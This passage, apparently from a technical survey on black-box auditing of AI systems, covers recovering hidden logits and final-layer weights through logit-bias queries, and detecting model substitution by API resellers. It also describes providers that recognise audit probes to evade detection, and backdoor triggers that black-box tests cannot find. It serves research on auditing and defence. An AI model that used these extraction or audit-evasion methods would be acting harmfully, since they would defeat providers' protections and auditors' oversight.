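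Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a program that sends every prompt to one of two existing models. For each prompt on which the two models score differently, the hidden bit is which model does better. They submitted up to 32,768 random routers and combined the useful ones by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the final router ranked first on the reused prompts in 48.5% of trials. When it revealed the task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks, this rose to 95.2%. The final router never ranked first on fresh prompts. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

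Developers can also inflate a score, without recovering any labels, by choosing which results to publish. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes the case of Llama 4. Before its launch, 27 private variants competed on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models' answers, and only the best result became public. By chance alone, the best of 27 equally good variants will score about two standard deviations above their average. The paper projects a gain of about 10 rating points at the usual number of votes, equivalent to winning 51.4% of votes against an equally good model.

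The largest measured leak came from training data, not leaderboard queries. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for test items that models had encountered in training and recalculated the models' scores with no credit for those items. The average for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base dropped only 1.5 points. Giving no credit probably overstates the effect, since a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. A limit on submissions cannot prevent this kind of leak, because the answers leak during training, before the first submission.

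## Language-model services that return only the top token

A language model writes text one token at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Each point of difference multiplies the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about 2.72, so if "yes" scores 2.2 points more than "no", it is about nine times as likely.

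Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models through a programming interface, which normally returns text without scores. With the temperature at zero, the service always picks the token with the highest score. An auditor who asks a screening model about two applicants and gets "yes" both times can't tell whether either decision was close. The scores would show this, and some services offer a setting that lets the auditor work them out from the top token alone.

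### What the services return

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists two settings. One returns the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities) of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The other, a token bias, lets the customer give each chosen token a number from −100 to 100, which the service adds to the token's score before picking one. A bias of −100 practically bans a token, while 100 practically forces it. In a help article, OpenAI suggests giving "pot" a bias of −100 in a sentence about what you need to make soup, after which the model might write "saucepan". Microsoft documents the same bias range for its hosting service, and Weights & Biases, another host, lists both settings.

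According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. Customers also cannot turn off its reasoning, the text it generates before answering. The scores behind the answer depend on this text, which may differ from one call to the next. OpenAI's help article says only that "supported" models accept token bias, so an auditor has to try each model.

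Users on OpenAI's forum have reported that its models differ in which log-probabilities and sampling controls they offer. In *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, a user quotes documentation that ruled out log-probabilities, token bias and custom temperature for the early reasoning models. GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the token it had picked but an empty list of alternatives, according to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. According to a user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a token bias but rejected requests for log-probabilities. An auditor of that model would see no scores but could still use the bias to influence which token came first.

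### Finding a score by halving

Suppose the top token is "yes" and the auditor wants to know how far behind "no" is. The auditor adds a bias to "no" and sends the same prompt again. If "no" now comes first, the gap is smaller than the bias; otherwise, it is larger. This is called a threshold query, and it gives the auditor one bit. It resembles comparison feedback, except that the auditor can add a bias of any size to one side.

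Say the gap is 6.3 and the auditor knows only that it lies between 0 and 16.

| Bias on "no" | Top token | The gap must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 0 and 8 |
| 4 | yes | 4 and 8 |
| 6 | yes | 6 and 8 |
| 7 | no | 6 and 7 |

Each query halves the interval, so b queries shrink it by a factor of 2^b. If the auditor starts with the full range from 0 to 100, ten queries leave an interval about 0.1 wide. Its midpoint gives the ratio between the two probabilities to within about 5%. By the counting argument, no other method can guarantee a narrower interval from the same number of yes/no answers.

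Without the bias, the auditor could send the prompt a thousand times at temperature zero and would get "yes" every time.

### The cost of a whole vocabulary

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used halving to recover the score of every token so that they could reconstruct hidden prompts, the instructions that a company puts in front of a customer's text. They trained a model that reconstructed 26.6% of test prompts exactly when given the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. It needed almost the whole list to do well, because unlikely tokens also carry information about the prompt.

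Morris and colleagues put the number of queries at the vocabulary size times the number of bits of precision. With ten bits of precision, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes 320,000 queries for a single prompt. They tested the method on a copy of Llama 2 that ran on their own computers and imitated a service that returns only the top token.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reduces the number of queries by biasing many tokens at once. If the auditor biases 300 tokens so that any of them might come first, the answer can take about 300 values instead of two and gives up to 8.2 bits. The returned token's score plus its bias must be at least as high as the same sum for every other token, so one answer narrows the intervals for many tokens' scores.

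As with match counts, an answer carries the most information when all its possible values are equally likely. Carlini and colleagues first set each bias using the midpoint of the token's interval, but some tokens were then returned much more often than others. Choosing the biases to even out the tokens' chances of being returned reduced the number of queries per score from 5.4 to 3.7.

The same study also covers services that return log-probabilities. If a bias lifts four tokens into the top five alongside a reference token, one query shows how all four compare with it. The method also works when the service returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only biases of 0 or −1. Lowering another token's score by 1 leaves slightly more probability for the rest, and the rise in the top token's log-probability shows how likely the lowered token was.

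| Each answer shows | Bias | Queries per score | Bits of precision | Queries for 32,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | Four tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 | 8,000 |
| One log-probability | 0 or −1 on one token | 1.0 | 6.1 | 32,000 |
| Top token | Many tokens | 3.7 | 18.0 | about 118,000 |
| Top token | One token | 10.0 | 7.2 | 320,000 |

The precision is the average number of bits on which the recovered and true scores agree, not the number of halvings.

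Carlini and colleagues used the counting argument to check how much further the result in the third row could improve. With 300 adjustable tokens and scores spread evenly over a range of 100, their formula gives a lower bound of about 3.0 queries per score at 18 bits of precision. As they acknowledge, real scores probably cluster, so a strategy that exploits the clustering might need fewer queries.

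### What the scores revealed about OpenAI's models

The scores also reveal the model's width. A language model computes its scores by multiplying a shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights, and the width is the length of that shorter list. If the width is 1,024, the auditor can collect 1,024 independent lists of scores from different prompts, but every further list is a combination of those. The auditor can therefore find the width by collecting lists until new ones are combinations of earlier ones, then counting the independent lists. A little over 1,024 scores from each prompt are enough to find a width of 1,024.

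With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models, using the method that reads several log-probabilities per query. Finding the width of the model ada, 1,024, cost $1 and took fewer than two million queries. Finding the width of babbage, 2,048, cost $2. They also recovered the last layer of weights in both models, up to a transformation that the outputs cannot reveal, for $4 in ada and $12 in babbage. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 cost $800. They estimated that extracting its last layer would cost $8,000 but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked them not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models.

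Both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped token biases from affecting the reported log-probabilities, so the cheap method in the first row of the table no longer works there. The bias still affects which token comes first, so the methods in the last two rows still work. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack costs a tenth as much when a service offers biases and log-probabilities together. The change therefore made recovery more expensive but did not prevent it. None of these methods work on a model that accepts no bias.

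### One query per example

An auditor who needs only an average over many inputs doesn't need individual scores, and one threshold query per input can be enough. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) showed this for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*. When a well-calibrated model gives statements an 80% probability of being true, about 80% of them are true.

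Their method asks the model whether a statement is true or false, with A and B as the possible answers. It adds 50 to the scores of both tokens, so that in practice no other token can win. It then adds a second bias to the token for "true" to set the threshold. For a threshold of 80%, this bias is −1.39, because a token that is four times as likely as its rival scores 1.39 points more. The model then answers "true" exactly when it gives "true" a probability of at least 80%. Plaud and colleagues checked 4,000 such answers against the models' actual scores, and all agreed.

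The auditor can't see the probability the model gives each statement, but can draw a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and check whether the probability reaches it. If the statement is true, the auditor records a penalty of 0 when the probability reaches t and 2(1 − t) when it doesn't. Suppose the model gives a true statement a probability of 0.7. Thresholds above 0.7 come up 30% of the time and give penalties between 0.6 and 0, with an average of 0.3, so the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. This equals the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, which here is the square of the 0.3 shortfall.

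This estimate is poor for any one statement, because the auditor records either 0 or a value between 0 and 0.6, but the errors average out over many statements. Plaud and colleagues proved that the random thresholds add at most 1/3 to the variance of each penalty, so with 1,000 statements they contribute a standard error of at most 0.018.

The restriction affects other measures more. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that the added variance has no upper limit. Plaud and colleagues reduce this variance by drawing more thresholds close to 0 and 1. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Their proven bound on the mean squared error of its estimate shrinks like N^(−2/5) for N examples, compared with N^(−2/3) when the auditor sees the probabilities. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes about 316 times as many examples, instead of 32 times. Plaud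 and colleagues leave open whether a better one-bit method exists.

The methods were then tested on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset and exam questions from MMLU converted into true/false statements. Most of the threshold answers were worked out from stored scores to save computing time. One test was temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence or underconfidence by multiplying every score difference by the same number. When 1,024 questions were used to choose that number, one threshold query per example achieved over 98% of the improvement that the full probabilities gave. Recovering each score by binary search, as Carlini and colleagues did, took five to six queries per example to match that result.

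Results for calibration error were similar, and halving needed four to five queries per example to match the one-bit method. Among one-query methods, the one-bit method was the most accurate in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions involved Qwen 2.5, whose probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that even a crude guess was nearly right.

Only two tokens matter in a true/false question, and an average doesn't need each score to many bits, so the saving may look small next to the hundreds of thousands of queries for a vocabulary. The auditor learns almost nothing about any single statement from this method. If a rejected applicant wants to know how close the decision was, the auditor still has to do the halvings for that application.

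Even a precisely measured score depends on how the question is worded. When Plaud and colleagues swapped the labels, so that A meant "false" instead of "true", the probability of the same answer changed by an average of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 4.0 points for Gemma 2. They therefore assigned the labels at random. An auditor who measured one applicant's score to three decimals with fixed labels might mostly be measuring the model's bias toward the letter A.

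### What the auditor can adjust

The number of queries needed to recover scores depends as much on which inputs the auditor can adjust as on how coarse the output is. Carlini and colleagues suggest that providers could replace the logit bias with a list of banned tokens. An auditor could then ban the top token to see the second, ban both to see the third, and continue until the whole vocabulary was ranked. This would take 31,999 queries if the service allowed enough bans. However, further bans on the same prompt would not reveal the gaps between the scores.

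An adjustable bias can also let an auditor measure a preference that the decisions alone never show. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version of Roy and colleagues' backend résumé. If the model gave its decision as a single token, without reasoning first, and its service accepted a bias, the auditor could raise the score of "reject" for each version until the decision changed. About ten queries per version would show how much closer each missing qualification brought the applicant to rejection.

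## Checking which language model a service runs when answers vary

An auditor who sends the same prompt twice often gets two different answers. Above temperature zero, this is deliberate, because the service draws each token at random according to its probability. At temperature zero, answers can still differ because computers round the sums behind each token's score, and the rounding can depend on how many requests the server processes together. The resulting differences in score are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) also lists the choice of graphics processor, software versions and compiler settings as causes.

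The model can also change. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Together announced the switch in its changelog, but a reseller that sends some requests to a cheaper model has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

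### What an unreliable comparison is worth

Suppose the auditor of the screening model compares two applications at a time, and each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. The auditor's remaining uncertainty about whether an answer is right, measured in bits, is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A two-way answer carries at most one bit, and the possibility of error reduces that to 1 − H(p), where H is the binary entropy. This is 0.53 bits at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5, where the answer is random. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't raise this limit, so an auditor needs at least about n/(1 − H(p)) comparisons to recover n bits with a negligible chance of error.

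| Chance that a comparison is right | Bits per comparison | Comparisons for n = 1,024, at least | With repetition, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | about 1,930 | about 7,700 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | about 5,430 | about 22,500 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | about 35,250 | about 148,500 |

When p is close to 0.5, the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the answer's advantage over a coin toss. An auditor therefore needs about 100 times as many comparisons when answers are right 51% of the time as when they are right 60% of the time.

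The simplest remedy is to repeat each comparison and take the majority answer. To get all 1,024 attributes right with 99% probability, the majority answer can be wrong for only about one attribute in 100,000. At p = 0.9 this takes 19 comparisons per attribute, or 19,456 in total. If the auditor instead stops as soon as one answer leads the other by six, the average falls to 7.5 comparisons per attribute. The last column of the table uses this rule, with a required lead of 11 at p = 0.75 and 29 at p = 0.6.

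Repetition still takes about four times as many queries as the lower bound, because the auditor makes each of the 1,024 answers reliable separately. The required lead grows with the logarithm of n, so the total number of queries grows like n log n, while the lower bound grows like n.

### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Majority voting works only if the errors are independent and the right answer is the more likely one. Order effects like those Roy and colleagues found can make the wrong answer more likely. Repeating the comparison in the same order would then make the auditor more confident in that answer, so the auditor also has to swap the order.

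The earlier conversation can also shift a model's answers consistently. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked models for random digits. A version of Google's Gemma answered 3 in 94% of cases in a fresh conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases late in a long one. Repeating the question more times in either setting would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer in that setting.

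If the model changes during the audit, the pooled answers may describe neither version. Chauvin and colleagues watch for such changes with prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. They found these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that gave different answers. A small change in the model's weights can break the tie, after which one of the two answers disappears. These prompts are poor for learning a preference, since the answer is close to a coin toss.

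They first collected 50 reference answers per prompt. They then monitored 53 services daily, using up to five prompts and three answers to each, so a check took at most 15 queries per service. In 23 days they found lasting changes in eight services, including the Mistral switch. An auditor can't learn from this method what changed or whether the change matters.

### Telling two known models apart

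Identifying the model behind a service takes far fewer queries than recovering its preferences. If the model must be one of two known models, the auditor needs only one bit of information, compared with 1,024 for the whole string. Suppose the two models prefer opposite applications in some comparison, and each gives its preferred answer 60% of the time. If the auditor repeats this comparison until one answer leads by 12, the auditor can identify the model with over 99% confidence after about 59 queries on average. Recovering the whole string from equally reliable answers takes at least 35,250 queries.

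No strategy can avoid the cost of noise altogether. You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, proved this while studying whether a model does anything that a mixture of other models could not. In the hard case, the model's true score is either 0 or γ on every input, and each reading has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss are to add up to at most 2δ, the auditor needs at least

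(2σ²/γ²) ln(1/(4δ))

queries. With σ = 5 points, γ = 1 point and a combined error of 2%, this comes to 161. Averaging the scores and checking whether the result is above half a point takes about 540.

Adaptive queries don't help here because every input is equally informative. Without noise, an auditor needs only d queries per model to recover d unknown coefficients exactly. With noise, repeating each query on the order of (σ²/γ²) log(Nd/δ) times is enough to compare N models. Both bounds therefore depend on σ²/γ² in the same way, so halving the gap γ between two models quadruples the number of queries needed.

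### Random numbers as a fingerprint

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use the random variation in a service's answers as evidence of which model it runs. Their audit, IRIS, is for gateways, companies that resell access to many models through one interface. They cite a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% failed a check of the model's identity.

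IRIS prompts the service for random output, such as a coin toss, a digit, a string of 16 bits or a string of eight digits. Language models are bad at producing randomness, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain openings or avoiding long runs. The auditor first collects labelled answers from the genuine model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on 179 features of the text. The classifier gives each new answer a suspicion score, which is higher when the answer is less like the genuine model's.

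Scores from separate queries add up, and the chance of confusing two models falls roughly exponentially with the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues estimate how fast this chance falls from batches of up to four answers, and use that rate to set the number of queries before they contact the suspect service. On the hardest probe they tried this on, a single random digit, their method reached the target reliability for 87% of model pairs at an average of about nine queries, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number of queries.

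The first test of IRIS used six sizes of the Qwen3 model. IRIS identified the right size 93% of the time from one 16-bit string and 99.8% of the time from eight. Among 17 models on the OpenRouter gateway, it identified the right model 68% of the time from one eight-digit string and 98% of the time from 32. With 45 models, its accuracy was 85% from eight strings. Single coin tosses worked badly even after 48 queries, as expected, since each answer carries at most one bit. Longer strings didn't reliably help, so an auditor does better to send more queries than to ask for longer answers.

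At temperature zero the method gains almost nothing from repetition, because the model keeps giving the same string.

### When only some requests go to the substitute

A gateway can make detection harder by sending only a fraction ε of requests to the cheaper model. Most answers then come from the genuine model, so averaging all the suspicion scores makes the substitution hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues instead count "tells", which are answers with suspicion scores that the genuine model rarely produces.

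Suppose the substitute answers each query with probability ε = 0.05, and half of its answers are tells. If the genuine model never produces a tell, seeing one is enough to show that the substitute is in use. Each query has a 2.5% chance of producing a tell, so the auditor needs 119 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In general, if the substitute produces tells at rate q and the auditor accepts a probability δ of missing it, about ln(1/δ)/(εq) queries are enough, a number that grows in proportion to 1/ε.

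Suppose that 5% of the genuine model's answers are tells too. The substitute then raises the overall rate only from 5% to 7.25%. The auditor needs about 1,220 queries to distinguish this rise from chance with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. Halving ε halves the rise, but random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries, so the number needed grows like 1/ε².

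| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Queries if the genuine model never gives tells | Queries if 5% of its answers are tells |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | about 350 |
| 5% | 119 | about 1,220 |
| 2.5% | 239 | about 4,480 |

This doesn't contradict You's lower bound. With normally distributed errors, any score is possible under either hypothesis, so no single answer can show for certain which hypothesis is true.

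On the commercial models, Zhang and colleagues found that the number of queries needed grew roughly as 1/ε for pairs that were different enough. For the median pair, 64 queries were enough at ε = 0.05, 32 at 0.1, 16 at 0.2 and 8 at 0.4. With that many queries, a batch of answers from the mixture looked more suspicious than an honest batch 95% of the time, but an auditor usually has only one batch and must decide from it whether to accuse the gateway.

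The test they built for that decision uses 80 queries and compares the share of tells with the genuine model's usual share, so the number of queries it needs grows like 1/ε². They tried it on mixtures they made from real answers. On average, it detected the substitute only 11% of the time at ε = 0.05, 30% at 0.1, 67% at 0.2 and 85% at 0.3, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest batches. These averages cover 218 of the 272 pairings of a claimed model and a substitute. They excluded the other 54 beforehand because the substitute's answers stood out too little, often because the two models were closely related.

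The test that needs fewer queries is hard to use safely because the auditor must know that the genuine model almost never gives a tell. For one tell in 60 queries to count as proof with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, the genuine model must give a tell in fewer than about 1 in 1,200 answers. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,600 genuine answers without a tell. Zhang and colleagues estimate that fractions well below 10% require tens of thousands of reference answers. An auditor can reuse these for many audits until the genuine model changes.

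Their 80-query test had a false-alarm rate of zero for the median pair but 56% for the worst one. A stricter version lowered the worst rate to 39% but also reduced detection at ε = 0.3 from 85% to 78%. The planned number of queries, 112 on average, is a rough guide. When they checked, it gave the intended 90% detection at ε = 0.3 for only 17.8% of the usable pairs, largely because they had set each pair's thresholds from about 33 answers.

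The method also assumes that the gateway chooses a model independently for each request. In a simulation at ε = 0.3, detection fell from 100% to 77% when the gateway sent requests to the substitute in runs of about 16. The estimated fraction was still correct on average, but its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 35% of the time.

### Comparing ordinary answers

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send the service 100 real user prompts, once each, instead of unusual ones, and generate 100 answers to every prompt with their own copy of the advertised model. For each prompt, they rank the service's answer among those 100 by how unexpected its words are given that copy's predictions. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. Too many ranks at one end, or in the middle, suggest a different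 model.

The audit takes 100 paid queries and 10,000 answers generated locally, and it requires a model whose weights are public. An earlier method, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compares two samples of text. The version that Zhu and colleagues tested collects ten answers to each of ten prompts, so a provider might notice the repeated prompts.

Each score is the detection rate averaged over tests in which the share of requests sent to the substitute ranged from 0 to 100%. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, the rank test scored 0.39 and the earlier method 0.21. For an 8-bit version, both scored under 0.05, about what false alarms alone would produce. A hidden prompt that removed the model's safety restrictions was much easier to detect, and the rank test scored 0.86 to 0.90.

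Detecting a difference doesn't prove that the provider cheated. Zhang and colleagues used IRIS on companies that host the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairings. Some used different numerical precision, but two that advertised the same precision were also easy to distinguish. An auditor who treats one deployment as the standard would accuse many providers of substituting another model when they had only chosen different settings.

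*API-TAIL* (2026) allows for variation caused by settings such as temperature. The auditor collects 200 answers and measures how surprising each one is under a local copy of the advertised model. A different temperature or penalty setting tends to shift all the answers together, so the auditor first chooses the temperature that best centres them, then counts those still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the most lenient result.

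The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% for each of 26 honest services. When a substitute handled 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. At 5%, the median detection rate was 55%. In the hardest setting, the substitute was an older Qwen release of the same size, served from the developer's own platform, and the method never detected it at 10%, even with 400 queries. Under the same allowance for honest variation, adapted versions of the rank test and *Model Equality Testing* never detected the main substitutes at 10% with 200 queries. An audit can therefore lose much of its sensitivity when it has to tolerate honest differences.

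### Providers that recognise an audit

A provider that recognises audit queries can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute, in which case more queries don't help. Tian trained a simple text classifier that recognised 98% of common audit probes, including requests for random numbers, while flagging only 1% of ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues disguised their probes, for instance by asking for the random bits inside a made-up device log. The disguised probes got past a filter that looked for bare strings of bits, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a provider able to recognise any request for randomness remains a threat.

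Tian studies a provider that answers the first four turns of a conversation with the genuine model and then switches to a substitute. This saves 52–61% of the cost of an eight-turn conversation, because later turns cost more, as each one resends everything before it. The substitute is also harder to detect because it picks up the style of the earlier answers. A classifier recognised DeepSeek in place of Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written every answer, but only 72% of the time after a switch.

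To account for the effect of earlier conversation, the auditor sends the full history at each audited turn to the genuine model four times through the official service, then ranks the suspect answer among the four replies. The audited turns are ordinary conversation, so they contain no special test prompts for the provider to recognise. If the provider is honest, the suspect answer is equally likely to take any of the five ranks, however much the history has shifted the model's style.

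One answer's rank among five is weak evidence, since an honest provider's answer comes last one time in five. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test of one turn can detect at most a quarter of substitutes, even if their answers always come last. Tian therefore combines the ranks from four turns, which takes 16 reference calls and costs about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. The combined test detected 81% of the substituted conversations and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of the honest ones. The provider and the auditor must use the same temperature and reasoning settings, or an honest provider's answers could rank low.

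## Hidden triggers that give no partial credit

A model can behave normally on every input except one. Suppose the screening model rejects unqualified applicants as it should, but always shortlists anyone whose application contains one exact combination of n answers. The model treats an application that is one answer away from this trigger the same as one that matches none of its answers. All inputs other than the trigger therefore tie, so exact scores are no more useful than a ranking.

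Each query that fails to set off the behaviour rules out only one pattern. Trying the 2^n patterns in random order takes (2^n + 1)/2 queries on average. Doerr calls this problem Needle and gives a theorem that no strategy does better. For n = 20, the average is 524,288.5 queries, whereas 21 would be enough if each correct bit raised the score. For n = 1,024, the average is about 2^1,023, a number with 308 digits.

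Adaptive strategies have no advantage, because every answer before the last is the same. With two possible answers, the counting argument gives a lower bound of only 20 queries for 20 bits, which is about 26,000 times too low. The argument allows up to one bit per answer, but the first answer carries only about 0.00002 bits, since the auditor already knows that it will almost certainly be normal.

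The number of queries needed depends on how many attributes the trigger fixes, not on how many the application contains. If the trigger fixes only 20 of 1,024 attributes and the model ignores the others, a random application contains it with probability 1 in 2^20, even if the auditor doesn't know which 20 matter. An auditor who submits random applications therefore needs about a million queries on average to find it. Checking a trigger that someone has already specified takes only a few queries.

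### Credit in blocks

A score might count blocks of k answers, giving a point for a block only if all k are right. This falls between counting every match and giving no partial credit. Suppose the hidden string has 64 bits, in eight blocks of eight. The auditor sends any application, then tries the other 255 values of the first block while leaving the rest unchanged. If the score rises, the block is now right, and if it falls, the block was right to begin with. Doing this for every block takes at most 1 + 8 × 255 = 2,041 queries. In general, the auditor needs about (n/k)·2^k queries.

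| Block size k, for n = 64 | Queries with this search, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 4 | 241 |
| 8 | 2,041 |
| 16 | 262,141 |
| 32 | 8.6 billion |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The auditor can save most of the 2,041 queries by testing all eight blocks at once. An application that repeats the same eight answers in every block scores one point for each block that has this value. After 255 such applications, the auditor knows which values occur and how often. Repeated halving then finds where they belong in at most 24 more queries, using a value that occurs in no block as filler, for a total of at most 279.

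But the factor 2^k remains. An auditor who knew seven of the eight blocks would still have to find the last one by trial and error, which takes about 128 queries on average.

### Credit in sequence

Suppose the screening software checks n requirements in a fixed order, stops at the first failure and reports how many the applicant passed. Theorists call this score LeadingOnes. Requirements after the first failure don't affect the score, whereas under the dictionary rule a lighter attribute can still break a tie.

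An auditor who knows the order can correct the first mismatch after each query. About half of the later answers are already right by chance, so this takes around n/2 queries on average, or 512 for n = 1,024.

If the auditor doesn't know the order, changing one attribute at a time works badly, because only one attribute can raise the score at any moment. *The Query Complexity of a Permutation-Based Variant of Mastermind* (Afshani, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a search by halving. Either the all-yes or the all-no application fails the first requirement and scores 0. The auditor reverses half of that application's answers. If the score rises, the first requirement is among the reversed answers; otherwise it is in the other half. Ten halvings isolate it among 1,024 attributes, and the auditor then looks for the second requirement in the same way. The whole search takes at most 10,241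 queries, which is on the order of n log n for n attributes.

A randomised strategy can search for the attributes behind many requirements at once. Suppose the auditor has an application that passes the first k requirements but doesn't know which attributes they depend on. The auditor keeps a separate list of candidate attributes for each requirement, and in each query reverses a random 1/k of every list. If the score drops to 4, for example, the application has failed the fifth requirement, so the attribute behind it must be among those reversed from the fifth list. The auditor can then cut that list to 1/k of its size. If the score doesn't drop below k, the auditor can remove the reversed attributes from every list. Afshani and colleagues refined this idea to reduce the number of queries to order n log log n, and proved that no strategy can improve on that order.

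They also proved that a deterministic strategy needs order n log n queries, because an oracle can keep giving the answer that leaves more candidates. Randomness therefore changes the order of growth here, though not for match counts.

Most of the queries are needed because the auditor doesn't know the order of the requirements. An auditor who already knew z could learn the order with n − 1 more queries, each reversing a single answer. The counting argument again gives too low a figure, roughly proportional to n, even though it accounts for the unknown order.

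These results are for exact scores. For rankings, Doerr and Winzen (2012) showed earlier, in *Black-Box Complexity*, that order n log n/log log n queries are enough, a smaller improvement over halving.

### Credit far from the target and credit close to it

It also matters where the partial credit is. Doerr's survey covers "jump" functions, which count matches as usual but return zero for any input other than z that is within ℓ positions of z or of its exact opposite. A simple evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the better input, can reach the edge of the zero region around z. It then has to get the last ℓ + 1 positions right in a single step, so the number of queries grows like n^(ℓ+1).

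The blank regions would hardly affect an auditor who sends random applications. With 1,024 attributes and ℓ = 100, nearly all random applications have between 448 and 576 matches, far from either region. The 220 random queries that identify z from match counts would work just as well here.

A trigger that tolerates small errors does the opposite, giving credit only close to the target. If a 20-bit trigger also fires when up to two bits are wrong, 211 of the 1,048,576 patterns set it off. An auditor who tries patterns in random order then finds one after about 5,000 queries on average, compared with 524,288 when the trigger requires an exact match.

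Once the auditor has a pattern that fires, 24 more queries identify the exact trigger. If the auditor reversed the pattern's bits one after another, the behaviour would certainly stop by the time all 20 were reversed. A binary search finds the point where it stops in five queries. The last pattern that still fires must have exactly two wrong bits. Reversing one of its right bits stops the behaviour, while reversing a wrong one doesn't, so the auditor can test the remaining 19 bits with one query each.

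Tolerating a few wrong bits helps little when the trigger is long. If a 64-bit trigger still fires with up to two wrong bits, 2,081 of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible patterns set it off, and finding one takes about 9 × 10^15 queries on average.

### Tests that rarely contain the trigger

Auditors of language models usually draw test prompts from a collection and check the answers, rather than working through a list of patterns. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses ε for the fraction of test inputs that contain the trigger and δ for the larger fraction of inputs in actual use that do. A self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather but sold in a snowy region has a small ε and a δ near 1.

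If the auditor draws tests independently, the first trigger appears after 1/ε tests on average. For ε = 0.001 this is 1,000 tests, and 2,996 tests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger.

Srivastava then asks how well such an auditor can estimate the average harm in actual use. Let L be the extra harm from a triggered answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compare a safe model with one that is identical except on triggered inputs. After m random tests, any estimate has an average error of at least

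(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for at least one of the two. The second factor is the probability that no test contains the trigger, in which case the auditor has seen nothing that could tell the models apart. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, the error is at least 4.5 percentage points after 100 tests and 1.8 points after 1,000.

For an auditor who chooses each input in light of earlier answers, the lower bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε). Srivastava scatters the triggers so that any input the auditor might choose has the same probability ε of being one, so choosing inputs adaptively doesn't help. But this also makes the triggers, on average, just as rare in actual use as in tests. The bound therefore has ε where the earlier one has δ, which makes it tiny. After 100 queries in the same example, it is only 0.02 percentage points, while an auditor who reported no extra harm would be wrong by 0.1 points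 on average. The theorem shows that adaptive queries can't find such a trigger quickly, but it doesn't show that they would miss a large danger.

Srivastava's result relies on the standard but unproven cryptographic assumption that some functions are practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. If this is true, there are models whose trigger is present in every input in actual use, but which no auditor with realistic computing time and without the key can tell from safe models by their answers.

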